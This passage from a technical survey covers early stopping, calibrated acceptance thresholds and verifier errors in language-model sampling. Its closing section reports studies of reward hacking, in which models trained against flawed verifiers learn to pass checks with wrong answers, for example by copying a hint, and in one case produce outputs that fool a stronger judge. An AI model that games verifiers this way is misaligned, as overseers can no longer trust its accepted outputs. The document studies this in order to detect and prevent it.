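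The delay is specific to this rule, which bounds the errors in all answers' shares at once and then triples the margin for safety. If its largest bet multiplies the wealth by 1.8, e-RWSC can certify that a unanimous answer has a majority after eight samples at the same 5% level, even though that is a stronger claim. No valid rule could do so at that level before the sixth sample, because if two answers each have a 50% share, the first five samples will all match 6% of the time. Certified stopping can therefore work within 20 samples, but only on prompts where the model is very consistent.

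### Stopping without a certificate

Uncertified rules stop sooner. One such rule, *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025), gives each sample a confidence score C, usually based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. It treats C as the probability that the sample gives the correct answer. With K possible answers, it multiplies each answer's weight by C for every sample that matches it and by (1 − C)/(K − 1) for every sample that doesn't. It then rescales the weights to add up to one and stops when the largest reaches a threshold.

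Suppose every sample answers 42 with 80% confidence, and the only alternative is "something else". The weight of 42 is 80% after one sample, 94% after two and 98% after three, so a system with a 95% threshold stops after three samples.

On five benchmarks with two 7-billion-parameter models, the most efficient practical version lowered the average number of samples from 16.0 to 6.7 and accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. On GPQA, where confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, it still needed 12.4 samples and lost 2.1 points. For each benchmark, Aghazadeh and colleagues generally report the lowest threshold that kept accuracy within 0.2 points of full voting, and finding that threshold requires labelled problems.

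They also prove that the chance of a wrong answer after early stopping is at most one minus the threshold, or 5% in the example. But the proof assumes that the confidence scores are exactly right and that all wrong answers are equally likely. Under these assumptions, the correct answer is always the most common one if confidence is above the level of guessing. This excludes models that are confidently wrong, which is where a limit on false acceptances matters most. Aghazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that with real confidence scores, the threshold is only a way to trade accuracy for speed.

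The savings thus come with no guaranteed limit on how often further samples would have changed the answer, or on how often the answer is wrong. CGES also never abstains, since it returns the leading answer if the budget runs out. Its average accuracy of 72.5% therefore means a false acceptance rate of 27.5% per run, almost the same as full voting's 27%.

### Adding labels

Limiting wrong answers requires labelled prompts. Mouzouni uses them to estimate how often the most common of ten answers is acceptable. For GPT-4.1, the estimate was 94.6% on school mathematics and 83.4% on a broad knowledge test. These are averages over a whole task, so they don't show which individual answers to accept.

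A designer can instead use the share of agreeing samples as a score and calibrate a threshold on complete runs that follow the same stopping rule, as described earlier. Each calibration prompt then needs only one label, for its most common answer. The system can accept fewer answers when samples often agree on a wrong one. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1 gave a wrong answer with at least 80% agreement in 37% of cases. Limiting false acceptances to 5% would require a threshold much higher than 80%, and if more than 5% of the questions had unanimous wrong answers, the system would have to abstain on every question.

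## How much compute does early acceptance save, and at what price?

A system that returns the first candidate above its threshold rarely uses its whole sampling budget. A stricter threshold reduces false acceptances, but the system then draws more samples and leaves more questions unanswered.

### Expected draws under a budget

Let p again be the chance that a single candidate passes, and suppose the draws are independent. The system draws candidate number k only if the first k − 1 all failed, which has probability (1 − p)^(k−1). Adding these up over a budget of N gives the expected number of draws:

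1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(N−1) = [1 − (1 − p)^N] / p.

With a budget of 32 draws, early acceptance uses an average of 9.7 draws if 10% of candidates pass, which saves 70% of the budget. If 1% pass, it uses an average of 27.5 and saves only 14%.

On a given prompt, a run returns an acceptable output with probability (*at*/p) × [1 − (1 − p)^N], where *a* is again the share of acceptable candidates and *t* is the chance that one of them passes. Dividing the expected number of draws by this probability gives an average of 1/(*at*) samples per acceptable output. This average doesn't depend on the budget, so a larger budget yields more acceptable outputs but uses proportionally more samples.

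### An example with normal scores

Suppose the scores of unacceptable candidates are normally distributed with mean 0 and those of acceptable candidates with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. One candidate in five is acceptable, and the budget is 32 samples. With a threshold of 1.645, a single unacceptable candidate has a 5% chance of passing. To keep the chance that any of 32 unacceptable candidates passes at 5%, the threshold has to be 2.95.

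| Rule | Average samples | Error among accepted outputs | Abstains | False acceptance rate if no candidate is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate above 1.645 | 5.9 | 24% | 0.3% | 81% |
| Best of 32, if above 1.645 | 32 | 7% | 0.3% | 81% |
| First candidate above 2.95 | 19.3 | 3.6% | 31% | 5% |
| Best of 32, if above 2.95 | 32 | 2.9% | 31% | 5% |

With early acceptance, the higher threshold uses more than three times as many samples as the lower one. Per 100 runs, it returns 21 fewer unacceptable outputs and 10 fewer acceptable ones. The number of samples used per acceptable answer rises from 8 to 29.

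The table also compares early acceptance with drawing all 32 candidates and picking the best. At the low threshold, stopping early saves 26 samples but more than triples the error rate among accepted outputs, because it accepts many bad candidates that a later good one would have outscored. At the high threshold, it saves 13 samples and the error rate rises only from 2.9% to 3.6%.

The designer could get part of this saving without a stopping rule by drawing fewer candidates. A fixed batch of 19 uses about as much compute as early acceptance uses on average with a threshold of 2.95. For a 5% risk, the fixed batch needs a threshold of 2.78, and it then abstains on 41% of runs, compared with 31% for early acceptance. Early acceptance therefore answers ten more prompts in every hundred.

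The strict rule saves almost no compute on a prompt with no acceptable candidates. It draws 31 candidates on average before stopping without accepting one, so a system with many such prompts uses much of its compute on them.

A score that better separates acceptable from unacceptable candidates improves all three quantities. The next table raises the mean score of the acceptable candidates and keeps the threshold at 2.95, because the unacceptable candidates score as before.

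| Mean score of acceptable candidates | Average samples | Error among accepted outputs | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.3 | 3.6% | 31% |
| 3 | 9.2 | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 5.8 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

In the last row, the strict threshold needs no more samples than the lenient one did with the weaker score. If the spread in scores came entirely from independent verifier errors, averaging four verifiers would halve the standard deviation, which is enough to get from the first row to the last. The system would then compute about 23 scores per run instead of 19 but generate only 6 candidates. Real verifiers share some of their errors, so the gain would be smaller.

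### Stopping when another sample isn't worth its price

Many adaptive sampling methods ignore errors and look only at cost. They build on Pandora's box, a problem that the economist Martin Weitzman solved in 1979. A player can open boxes that contain random prizes, pays a fixed price for each, and keeps the best prize found. If all boxes are alike, the player should stop once the best prize so far is at least τ, where τ satisfies

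E[max(v − τ, 0)] = c.

Here v is the prize in the next box and c is the price of opening it. The left side is the expected improvement over a prize of τ. If the player already has a prize larger than τ, opening another box costs more than it is expected to add.

For language models, a box is a sample and the prize is its score. Because scores aren't comparable between prompts, Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, replace each score with its percentile among the outputs that the model would write for the same prompt. Percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the expected improvement on τ is (1 − τ)²/2, and the threshold is

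τ = 1 − √(2c).

If the compute for one sample is worth half a percentile point (c = 0.005), τ is the 90th percentile. One candidate in ten exceeds it, so the system draws ten on average. The accepted candidate lies between the 90th and 100th percentiles, and at the 95th on average.

Best-of-N reaches an average percentile of N/(N + 1), so it needs 19 samples to get to the 95th. In general, stopping after n draws on average gives a percentile of 1 − 1/(2n). This equals N/(N + 1) when

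n = (N + 1)/2.

One-at-a-time stopping therefore matches the expected quality of best-of-N with about half the samples. Jacobson and colleagues point out that no rule that uses only the scores so far can do better on this measure.

We can't infer the false acceptance rate from this result, because a percentile compares an output only with the model's other outputs. In the normal-score example, the 90th percentile is a score of 2.16, and 12% of the candidates above it are unacceptable. If 2% of candidates were acceptable instead of 20%, the 90th percentile would be 1.36, and 85% of the candidates above it would be unacceptable. If none were acceptable, every run would end in a false acceptance. The system would draw ten samples on average in all three cases and would never abstain.

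A designer can include a penalty for wrong answers in the prize, as Stroebl and colleagues did when looking for the best number of attempts. The rule then balances errors against compute, but it doesn't limit how often errors happen. It is safer to decide separately whether a candidate may be returned and when to give up and abstain. The whole-run threshold described earlier holds for any stopping rule, so the system can use it for the first decision and consider compute only in the second.

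### When the score distribution is unknown

Weitzman's rule assumes that the player knows how the prizes are distributed. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, estimate this distribution during the run. After a minimum number of samples, their method fits a curve to the upper half of the scores and calculates the stopping threshold from it. While there are few samples, the method biases the threshold upward so that uncertainty leads to more sampling. The threshold settles as the estimate becomes more precise.

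To make prompts comparable, they first estimate a benchmark score κ, the 99th percentile of the model's outputs on that prompt. They then convert a score v into an "acceptance rate",

min(2e^v / (e^v + e^κ), 1).

An output that scores at least the benchmark κ has an acceptance rate of 100%, and one that scores one point below κ has a rate of 54%. The rate doesn't measure whether a user would find the output good enough, because a poor model has a low benchmark, which its best outputs meet as easily as a good model's best outputs meet a higher one.

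The experiments used 200 prompts, four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and two reward models. Kalayci and colleagues stored 960 responses for each combination and replayed them in 100 random orders. At acceptance-rate targets of 75% and above, their method needed 15–35% fewer samples than the fixed N that reached the same rate, with the largest savings at the strictest targets. When both methods used the same number of samples on average, the adaptive method found the higher-scoring response in more than 54% of comparisons at most settings of the per-sample penalty, with ties counted as half. The savings are well below the theoretical 50%, presumably because the method uses samples to learn the distribution of scores. All of these results concern the reward models' scores, and nobody checked whether the responses were acceptable.

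### Waiting time

A server can often generate many candidates at once, but a system that checks each candidate before deciding whether to generate another has to wait for each one to finish. If a response takes five seconds, a parallel batch of 19 takes about five seconds, while ten samples in sequence take 50 seconds. The sequential system generates nine fewer samples, but the user waits about ten times as long.

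Jacobson and colleagues compromise with at most two batches. After the first, the system compares the expected improvement from a second batch with its price in samples and in waiting time. If the best candidate so far is at percentile u, a second batch of M candidates improves on it by an average of

M/(M + 1) − u + u^(M+1)/(M + 1).

With u at the 90th percentile, 20 more candidates add 5.8 percentile points on average. With u at the 95th, they add 1.9.

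A busy server or a long prompt slows down both batches, so the first batch's time helps predict the second's. The system therefore accepts a lower percentile after a slow first batch. Jacobson and colleagues tested this in simulations with stored scores and artificial waiting times, in which the first batch's time predicted the second's as well as possible. The next table gives the combined savings in samples and waiting time compared with best-of-40 at the same quality.

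| Price of waiting one second | Time per batch | Saving with a fixed threshold | Saving when the threshold depends on the first batch's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| 100 samples | Independent of batch size | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 100 samples | Half of it grows with batch size | −0.1% | 2.6% |
| 100 samples | Proportional to batch size | 9.9% | 28.2% |

When delay doesn't matter, the two-batch method saves 10.1% of the samples. It would save 25.0% if each candidate's percentile were known rather than estimated, and fully sequential sampling could save 48.75%. When delay matters a lot and the server can generate any number of candidates in parallel, the best policy is a single batch, so early acceptance saves no samples. Stopping early helps most on a full server that processes candidates one at a time, because each sample avoided also shortens the wait.

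An acceptance threshold that falls when the server is slow would be dangerous. Users at busy times would receive worse outputs, as Jacobson and colleagues note, and a calibration based on the usual threshold would no longer apply. Giving up sooner on a busy server avoids this problem if the system then abstains.

Rho and Lee measured the actual running time of the inference accelerator, the fast version of their method, which keeps the threshold at zero. With two batches of 16, the average time fell 23%, from 7.98 seconds for best-of-32 to 6.16 seconds. As mentioned earlier, false acceptances rose slightly, from 210 to 225, a difference small enough to be chance. With the same threshold and candidates, both methods return a candidate in exactly the same runs. The accelerator can make additional errors only by returning the best of the first 16 candidates when the second batch would have contained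 a better one.

The method saved at most 43% of the samples, because about 13% of its runs found nothing above zero and used both batches. If it saved close to 43%, it cut time by only about half as much as it cut compute, probably because a batch of 16 takes more than half as long as a batch of 32.

### Two thresholds within one chain of reasoning

Waiting time is less of an obstacle when a model writes one long chain of reasoning, because it has to write the chain in order anyway. Stopping sooner saves both compute and time. At regular points, the system can take what counts as a look by interrupting the model, asking for its current answer, and measuring its confidence in that answer.

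Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, use two thresholds. When confidence rises above the upper one, the system stops and returns the answer. When confidence falls below the lower one, the system gives up and passes the question to an expert. The lower threshold rises as the model uses up its token budget B. With λ as the upper threshold and ω as the number of tokens so far, it is

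λ × σ(k(ω − B/2)),

where σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model and k sets how steeply the threshold rises. Halfway through the budget, confidence must have reached half the upper threshold, whatever the value of k.

The user sets a separate limit for each kind of error. For the upper threshold, an error is a confident stop with a wrong answer. The limit applies to the share of all questions on which this happens, which equals the false acceptance rate per run if the system abstains when the budget runs out. For the lower threshold, the loss is the share of the remaining checks at which the model would have had the right answer. If the system gives up with 60 checks to go and the model would have been right at only the last 12, the loss is 0.2, although full reasoning would have solved the problem. If all abandoned questions were like this one, a limit of 5% would allow the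 system to give up on a quarter of all questions, even though it could have solved them.

To choose a threshold, Wang and colleagues measure the loss of each option on n labelled questions and add a safety margin of

√(log(1/δ) / (2n)),

where δ is the permitted chance that the limit fails. They keep the options whose total is within the limit and pick the one that wastes the least computation. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any loss between 0 and 1 but is very cautious when errors are rare. With n = 50, the number of questions in their main test, and δ at 5%, it is 17 percentage points, so no threshold could meet a 10% limit. A 5% limit would take 600 questions without an error, compared with 59 under the binomial formula. The margin also covers only a single option chosen in advance, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, while they search a whole grid. In their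 tests with 40 random splits of a set of competition problems, the error nevertheless stayed within the limit.

They caution that the guarantee for the upper threshold holds only partially once the lower one is in use, because they then calculate the error rate among only the questions that the system didn't abandon. Suppose the system makes 10 confident errors on 100 questions. If the lower threshold removes 40 other questions, the error rate rises from 10% to 17%. But the number of confident errors can't increase, since the lower threshold only turns some answers into abstentions. The limit on the false acceptance rate per run therefore still holds, but the error rate among accepted outputs can exceed it.

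Which threshold saves more depends on how many questions the model can't solve. Wang and colleagues mixed mathematics and science questions so that Qwen3-8B could solve three quarters, half or a quarter of them. With three quarters solvable, the upper threshold accounted for most of the savings. With half or fewer, many runs never reached the upper threshold and used their full budget, and adding the lower threshold gave similar accuracy with fewer tokens. In repeated sampling, a rule for giving up early could save some of the 31 samples drawn for each hopeless prompt under the strict threshold in the normal-score example.

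### A fixed budget with the same risk

Researchers usually report the savings from early-exit methods relative to full reasoning. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) argue that the fair comparison is with a fixed token budget that cuts every chain off at the same length. A fixed budget needs no confidence signal and only one interruption.

They limit a different error, the share of questions that the model would answer correctly with full reasoning but gets wrong with shortened reasoning. Questions it gets wrong either way don't count, so the limit controls how much accuracy the system can lose by stopping early, but not how often it returns a wrong answer. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, one model was right 60.4% of the time with full reasoning and 58.7% with the learned stopping rule. The rule met the 5% limit even though the model answered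 41% of the questions incorrectly.

One of their examples shows why stopping early is risky. The problem gives Darrell's and Allen's ages as being in the ratio 7:11 and adding up to 162, and asks how old Allen will be in ten years. The correct answer is 109. Qwen3-32B reasoned for 1,060 tokens, and its provisional answers at seven points were 99, 99, 112, 119, 109, 109 and 109. A rule that stops at the first repeated answer, as some agreement rules do, would have returned 99, which is Allen's present age. A fixed budget of 512 tokens would have halved the reasoning and returned the right answer.

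Under the learned rule, LearnStop, the model gives a provisional answer at up to 14 points. A logistic regression then uses eight features, such as the model's confidence and how often the answer has stayed the same, to estimate whether stopping is safe. Dong and colleagues used Learn Then Test to calibrate LearnStop's threshold and the length of the fixed budget, at the same 5% limit and with 95% confidence. They compared the two methods on 15 model-task combinations.

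| Task and model | Tokens saved, fixed budget | Tokens saved, LearnStop |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K), Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 50.6% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500), Qwen3-8B | 13.7% | 25.2% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), Qwen3-32B | 4.7% | 19.2% |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro), Qwen3-32B | 33.4% | 19.2% |
| Average of all 15 combinations | 20.5% | 22.7% |

On average, LearnStop's learned rule barely beats a fixed budget, but the differences on individual tasks are large. LearnStop does well when questions need very different amounts of reasoning. On the science questions, one in ten correct answers settled only after roughly 6,000 to 7,500 tokens. A fixed budget has to be large enough for these, while LearnStop can stop earlier on the rest.

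On MMLU-Pro, the fixed budget leads because of the questions that full reasoning gets wrong. Stopping early on these saves tokens without counting against the limit. This saving is of little use to a designer who wants to limit false acceptances, because the system only reaches the wrong answers sooner. LearnStop's training uses the same definition of error, so stopping counts as safe whenever full reasoning would fail anyway. When Dong and colleagues trained the same classifier to predict whether the provisional answer was correct, it saved 3.6 to 9.7 percentage points less on the mathematics tasks with Qwen3 models. They still calibrated that version to the original limit, so the comparison doesn't show how much a limit on wrong answers would reduce the savings.

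Rules based on a single signal did worse. Four of them, calibrated together, saved less than the fixed budget did in 13 of the 15 combinations. If a model is sometimes confident in a wrong answer that it would later correct, only a very high threshold meets a 5% limit, and few questions reach it. Better confidence estimates should therefore save compute, as a better score did in the normal-score example. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares three ways of training a model on problems from a mathematics competition. All three models stayed within the risk limit, but the one with the best-calibrated confidence used fewer tokens at comparable target accuracies.

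The choice of test affects the saving even more. When Dong and colleagues replaced the binomial formula with Hoeffding's inequality, LearnStop's average saving fell from 22.7% to 0.9%.

Which method is better also depends on the price of each check. On the operator's own server, asking for a provisional answer takes only a few tokens, because the server keeps the earlier reasoning in memory. A commercial provider may charge for sending that reasoning again. For the mathematics tasks with Qwen3 models, LearnStop with 14 checks lost its advantage once a resent token cost between 2.6% and 7.9% as much as a generated one. Dong and colleagues put the usual undiscounted price at about 25%. Checking less often helps. With four checks instead of 14, LearnStop stayed ahead on GSM8K with Qwen3-32B up to a price of 34%, though it saved fewer tokens when checks were cheap.

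An operator can calibrate both methods and then choose between them. Dong and colleagues gave each method half of the permitted 5% chance of failure and, of those that passed, used the one that needed less compute. This saved 23.7% on average, slightly more than always using LearnStop. Halving the allowance makes each test stricter, so a method that makes no errors needs 72 labelled questions to pass instead of 59. On the science questions with Qwen3-32B, where only 99 calibration questions were available, the combined method saved 7.6%, while LearnStop alone saved 19.2%.

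LearnStop also needs labelled questions for training, and generating the model's reasoning on them uses tokens. Where LearnStop was better than the fixed budget, it took 2,170 to 5,210 user requests to save as many tokens as were used on the full training set of about 500 questions. With only 50 training questions, it took 330 to 1,480 requests, but in four of seven cases the advantage over the fixed budget shrank by more than half. These figures don't include the resources needed to find the correct answers.

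On a server running Qwen3-8B, average response time fell in proportion to the number of tokens. The fixed budget helped most with the slowest requests, because it cuts only long chains. On MMLU-Pro, one request in ten took longer than 139 seconds with full reasoning, than 63 seconds with LearnStop and than 48 seconds with the fixed budget.

Training a model to reason less can save more tokens than any of these rules, but without a guarantee. AdaptThink-7B, trained to skip reasoning on easy questions, used 56% fewer tokens on MATH-500 than the model it was built from, compared with 25% fewer for the best calibrated rule. Only 3.4% of all MATH-500 problems were ones that the original model solved and AdaptThink-7B failed. On MMLU-Pro, that share was 9.5%, almost twice the limit that the calibrated rules had to meet, and AdaptThink-7B saved fewer tokens than the fixed budget.

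## When does the calibration fail, and what protection remains?

A 5% limit on the false acceptance rate applies to the average over prompts, so the errors can cluster on a few of them. Suppose a system handles 800 prompts, of which 100 are hard. It returns an unacceptable output on 40 of the hard prompts and on none of the others. The false acceptance rate is 40/800, or 5%, which meets the limit, but someone who asks only hard questions gets an unacceptable output 40% of the time.

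### Separate thresholds for groups of prompts

Ideally, the 5% limit would hold for each prompt. Ye, Pan and Li (2026) point out in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* that no method can guarantee this exactly without further assumptions. A new prompt usually isn't in the calibration set, so the labels can't rule out that it is an exception.

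The designer can set a limit for each group of prompts by dividing the calibration prompts into groups, for example by subject or length, and calibrating a threshold for each. In the example, the hard prompts would get a higher threshold, and the designer could lower the threshold for the rest. The designer has to define the groups without using the calibration labels, and the system has to be able to assign each new prompt to its group.

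This takes much more labelled data, because every group needs its own calibration set. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) uses group-wise calibration on pupils' algebra mistakes and applies the minimum size mentioned earlier, about 20 examples for a 5% limit, to each group.

Thresholds based on so few examples are unreliable. With 20 prompts in a group, there is a 12% chance that the group's true rate is above 10%. With eight such groups, there is a 65% chance that at least one is above 10%. To be 95% confident that all eight groups have true rates of at most 5%, the designer needs 99 runs per group, or 792 in total, with no maximum above the threshold. For a single threshold, the designer needs 59. If only one prompt in a hundred belongs to a group, finding 99 of them means collecting nearly 10,000 prompts.

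Separate thresholds can even widen the gaps between groups, as *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) shows for survey respondents. With one threshold and a 90% target, the prediction sets contained the true answer for 86.7% to 92.3% of people, depending on their race and education. Separate thresholds for the twelve groups made the differences larger for one of the prediction models, because they fit chance patterns in the smaller groups.

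*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem by arranging groups in a tree, from all questions down to, say, hard questions in one subject. The system tries the smallest group's threshold first. If the answer fails, or the group had too little data to set a threshold, it tries the next larger group's. The questions that reach a larger group's threshold are harder than average for that group, so the method calibrates that threshold on those questions only.

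The tests used multiple-choice questions and set a limit on the error among accepted outputs. With a single threshold, the error exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials after the mix of groups changed. On a set of school science questions, the tree of thresholds kept the error within the limit in all 500 trials with the two more accurate models, but the share of questions answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower. Without the division by difficulty, the violation rate returned to 11%, the same as for a single threshold. On the harder MMLU-Pro benchmark, Qwen3-4B abstained on every question.

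Ye and colleagues avoid fixed groups by using quantile regression to fit the threshold as a function of the prompt's features. They aim to return a set containing at least one correct answer, so harder prompts get more lenient thresholds. A designer who wants to limit false acceptances could use the same technique to predict the highest score among a run's unacceptable candidates. Hard prompts would then usually get stricter thresholds.

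### Pooling scores from unlike prompts

Rho and Lee pool scores from many hard prompts and calibrate as if each prompt had the pooled score distribution. (The pool also leaves out the prompts that most often fool the reward model, as described earlier.) Let F_x(τ) be the share of prompt x's candidates that score no higher than τ. The pooled share F(τ) is the average of F_x(τ) over the prompts.

If the candidates for a prompt are independent, the chance that none of N passes is F_x(τ)^N. The curve u^N bends upward, so Jensen's inequality applies:

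average of F_x(τ)^N ≥ F(τ)^N.

The left side is the true chance that the system accepts nothing on a random hard prompt, and the right side is the chance the calibration assumes. So for a single look, averaged over hard prompts like those in the pool, the system accepts no more often than planned.

The false acceptance rate on an individual prompt can be far above the target. Suppose the target is 5% with 32 candidates per prompt, so that 0.16% of the pooled scores are above the threshold. If all of these scores come from a tenth of the prompts, 1.6% of the candidates for those prompts pass. The chance that at least one of 32 passes is then 40% on those prompts and zero on the others, which averages to 4%, below the target.

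With several looks, this margin may not offset the extra risk that Rho and Lee's thresholds allow. If all prompts have the same score distribution, the two sides of the inequality are equal, so there is no margin.

Failures can cluster on particular inputs, which makes abstention more common. In *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, Zhang (2026) tested a small language model that translated sentences into a formal notation, using a program to check whether each output was well formed. After training on only 600 sentences, the model produced no valid output in eight attempts for 10.2% of inputs, 13 times the share expected if failures were independent. Zhang also shows that if failure rates follow a beta distribution across inputs, the share of inputs without a valid output shrinks only as a power of the number of attempts. When that power is one half, halving the share takes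 four times as many attempts.

Calibrating on whole runs corrects the average for clustering, but it doesn't protect the worst tenth of prompts, which need their own threshold.

### When the prompts or the system change

Calibration on past prompts assumes exchangeability, so the false acceptance rate can exceed its limit if the mix of prompts changes. In the opening example, the rate rises from 5% to 20% if hard prompts become half of all prompts instead of an eighth. Thresholds calibrated for each group would still be valid, because only the sizes of the groups have changed.

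Weighted calibration is another way to correct for a new mix. Each calibration prompt gets a weight w, which is its probability among the new prompts divided by its probability among the old ones. Here the weights are 4 for hard prompts and 0.57 for the rest. As before, M is the highest score among a run's unacceptable candidates. The designer picks the lowest threshold τ for which

(sum of w over runs with M > τ, plus w_new) / (sum of all w, plus w_new) ≤ α,

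where w_new is the weight of the prompt to be answered. With equal weights, this is the ordinary whole-run threshold.

The weights are usually unknown, but a classifier trained to distinguish old prompts from new ones can estimate them. If it assigns a prompt probability c of being new, that prompt's weight is proportional to c/(1 − c). Training the classifier requires no acceptability labels. Unequal weights make the data less informative, so the 800 calibration prompts would be about as informative as 350 equally weighted ones.

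Weighted calibration also assumes that the system behaves as before on any given prompt, and that every kind of new prompt already appears in the calibration data. If users start writing in a language that the calibration data doesn't contain, reweighting can't correct for it.

Replacing the generator or the scorer changes the scores. Gupta and Joshi's review of 58 studies of verifier errors describes a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. If the generator changes, the designer has to collect and label new runs. If only the scorer changes, the designer can rescore the stored candidates and keep their labels, provided the generator never saw the old scores during a run. Any unlabelled candidates that the new scorer ranks near the top also need labels. For small changes, Cho and Sun's drift bound shows how quickly a limit based on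 accumulated evidence weakens.

Online recalibration instead adjusts the threshold after every run. Let e be 1 if the run ended in a false acceptance and 0 otherwise. The next threshold is

τ_next = τ + η(e − α),

where η is the step size. With α at 5%, a false acceptance raises the threshold by as much as 19 other runs lower it.

Adding up these changes over T runs shows that

average of e = α + (τ_final − τ_start)/(ηT).

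If scores can't exceed 1, the threshold can't rise much above 1 either, because nothing passes once it gets there. With a starting threshold of 0.5 and steps of 0.05, the false acceptance rate over 1,000 runs is therefore at most 6.1%, even if the prompts, the generator and the scorer all change.

This limit covers only the average over the whole period. A long series of easy prompts lowers the threshold, so the system is at its most lenient if hard prompts follow. The method also depends on learning promptly whether each returned output was acceptable. If users report only half of the bad outputs they receive, the method can hold the reported rate near 5% while the true rate is near 10%.

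### Wrong labels

Every guarantee so far applies to the label "acceptable", however it was assigned. Suppose a system returns 80 outputs in 100 runs, and the labelling process would reject 5 of them but miss faults in another 3. The 5% limit holds according to the labels, but the actual false acceptance rate is 8% of runs. A larger calibration set wouldn't reduce the difference, because every new label comes from the same process.

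Errors of this kind are common even in standard benchmarks. Gupta and Joshi cite studies that found faults in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval and about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a set of judgements on steps in mathematical reasoning. Tests can also accept wrong answers. An automated attacker found a program change known to be wrong that still passed the tests on 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Even a proof checker establishes only that a proof matches its formal statement, which may not express the intended problem.

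Asking several language models to label each output helps less than it might seem to. In one of the studies Gupta and Joshi cite, the errors of nine leading models were so similar that their combined labels provided about as much information as two independent votes. If the scorer is a similar model, it is likely to give high scores to the bad outputs that the labellers miss.

Labelling good outputs as bad is safer than the reverse, but it can make the system useless. Suppose half of the 32 candidates for an easy prompt are acceptable, and the labeller wrongly rejects 1% of these. Then at least one good candidate is labelled bad in 15% of runs, and in those runs M is at least as high as that candidate's score. Since 15% is more than 5%, a 5% limit may require a threshold above the scores of most good outputs.

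A second check of the few runs that determine the threshold can correct this. But rechecking only candidates labelled as bad can only lower the threshold, and it misses bad candidates labelled as good. High-scoring candidates labelled as good therefore need the same check.

Experts can also check a random sample of returned outputs that were given an ordinary label of "acceptable" to measure how many are actually bad. If all 299 outputs in a sample are acceptable, the designer can be 95% confident that at most 1% of such outputs are bad. The limit on the false acceptance rate then rises from 5% to 6%. This still assumes that the experts are right.

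### Generators trained against the scorer

Developers often train a model by reinforcement learning with the same kind of automatic check that later decides which outputs to return. Training makes the outputs that the check accepts more likely, including bad ones it accepts by mistake. The trained model's bad outputs then tend to score higher than those in a calibration set collected before training, so the old threshold is too low.

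Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, produced an extreme case with a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The task was to replace digits in a sequence according to rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right final digits and a wrong beginning, so the model could pass by copying it. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that would pass, and 40% wrong answers that would fail. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

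The outcome depends on how the model behaves before training. In a simpler simulation, Moya and colleagues varied the initial share of errors among accepted answers. At 10%, correctness rose throughout training. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start.

They also prove that, in general, the problem can't be detected from the training record alone. The record contains the prompts, answers, verifier's decisions and everything calculated from them. It would look the same whether every accepted answer was correct or some were wrong, because correctness affects training only through the verifier. Checking some accepted answers against the true standard provides the missing information. The researchers used such checks to steer training away from accepted errors. With every accepted answer checked, 97.2% of the model's answers were correct, compared with 95.2%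 when a quarter were checked.

In more realistic training, errors also grew under a weak verifier. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions. A verifier decided which criteria on a list each answer met, and three stronger models served as the reference. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted how many of the newly credited criteria all three reference models considered unmet.

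| Verifier used in training | Wrong new credits, medicine | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Testing the weak verifier before training would have given little warning. On medical answers from the untrained model, the verifier wrongly gave credit in only 10.3% of all its decisions. That figure has a different denominator, but it shows how an error rate measured on old outputs can understate the errors that training later rewards.

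Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no reference models. They had the model write answers with the criteria provided, then measured how much less probability it assigned to the same answers without the criteria. This gap shrank as true quality improved and stopped shrinking at about the point where training with the weak verifier stopped helping. The result is compatible with Moya and colleagues' proof, which rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible standard of correctness. The model may already contain some information about good answers, and the criteria add information that the verifier's decisions lack.

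The effect of training depends on which wrong answers a verifier accepts, not just how many. In *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026), a tiny model learned to multiply single digits, and the verifier accepted one wrong answer to each of 64 problems. Before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of the accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, training reduced that share to 2.5%. When all 64 had the same one, the share after training averaged 16.0%, though the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. A wrong answer that passes on only one problem earns no reward on the other 63, so training discourages it. Two repairs that removed the same number of verifier errors led to accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart.

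Some verifier errors do little harm in training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which weak programming tests raised the training reward without changing accuracy on held-out tests. Wrong programs that passed the weak tests didn't become more common over 800 steps. They conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors the model can find and repeat may ruin it.

After training, the designer has to recalibrate on the new model's outputs, using labels from the true standard. Using a different scorer for the final decision may help, but it can share the first one's weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that was trained against one judge and produced outputs that also fooled the stronger judge meant to check them.

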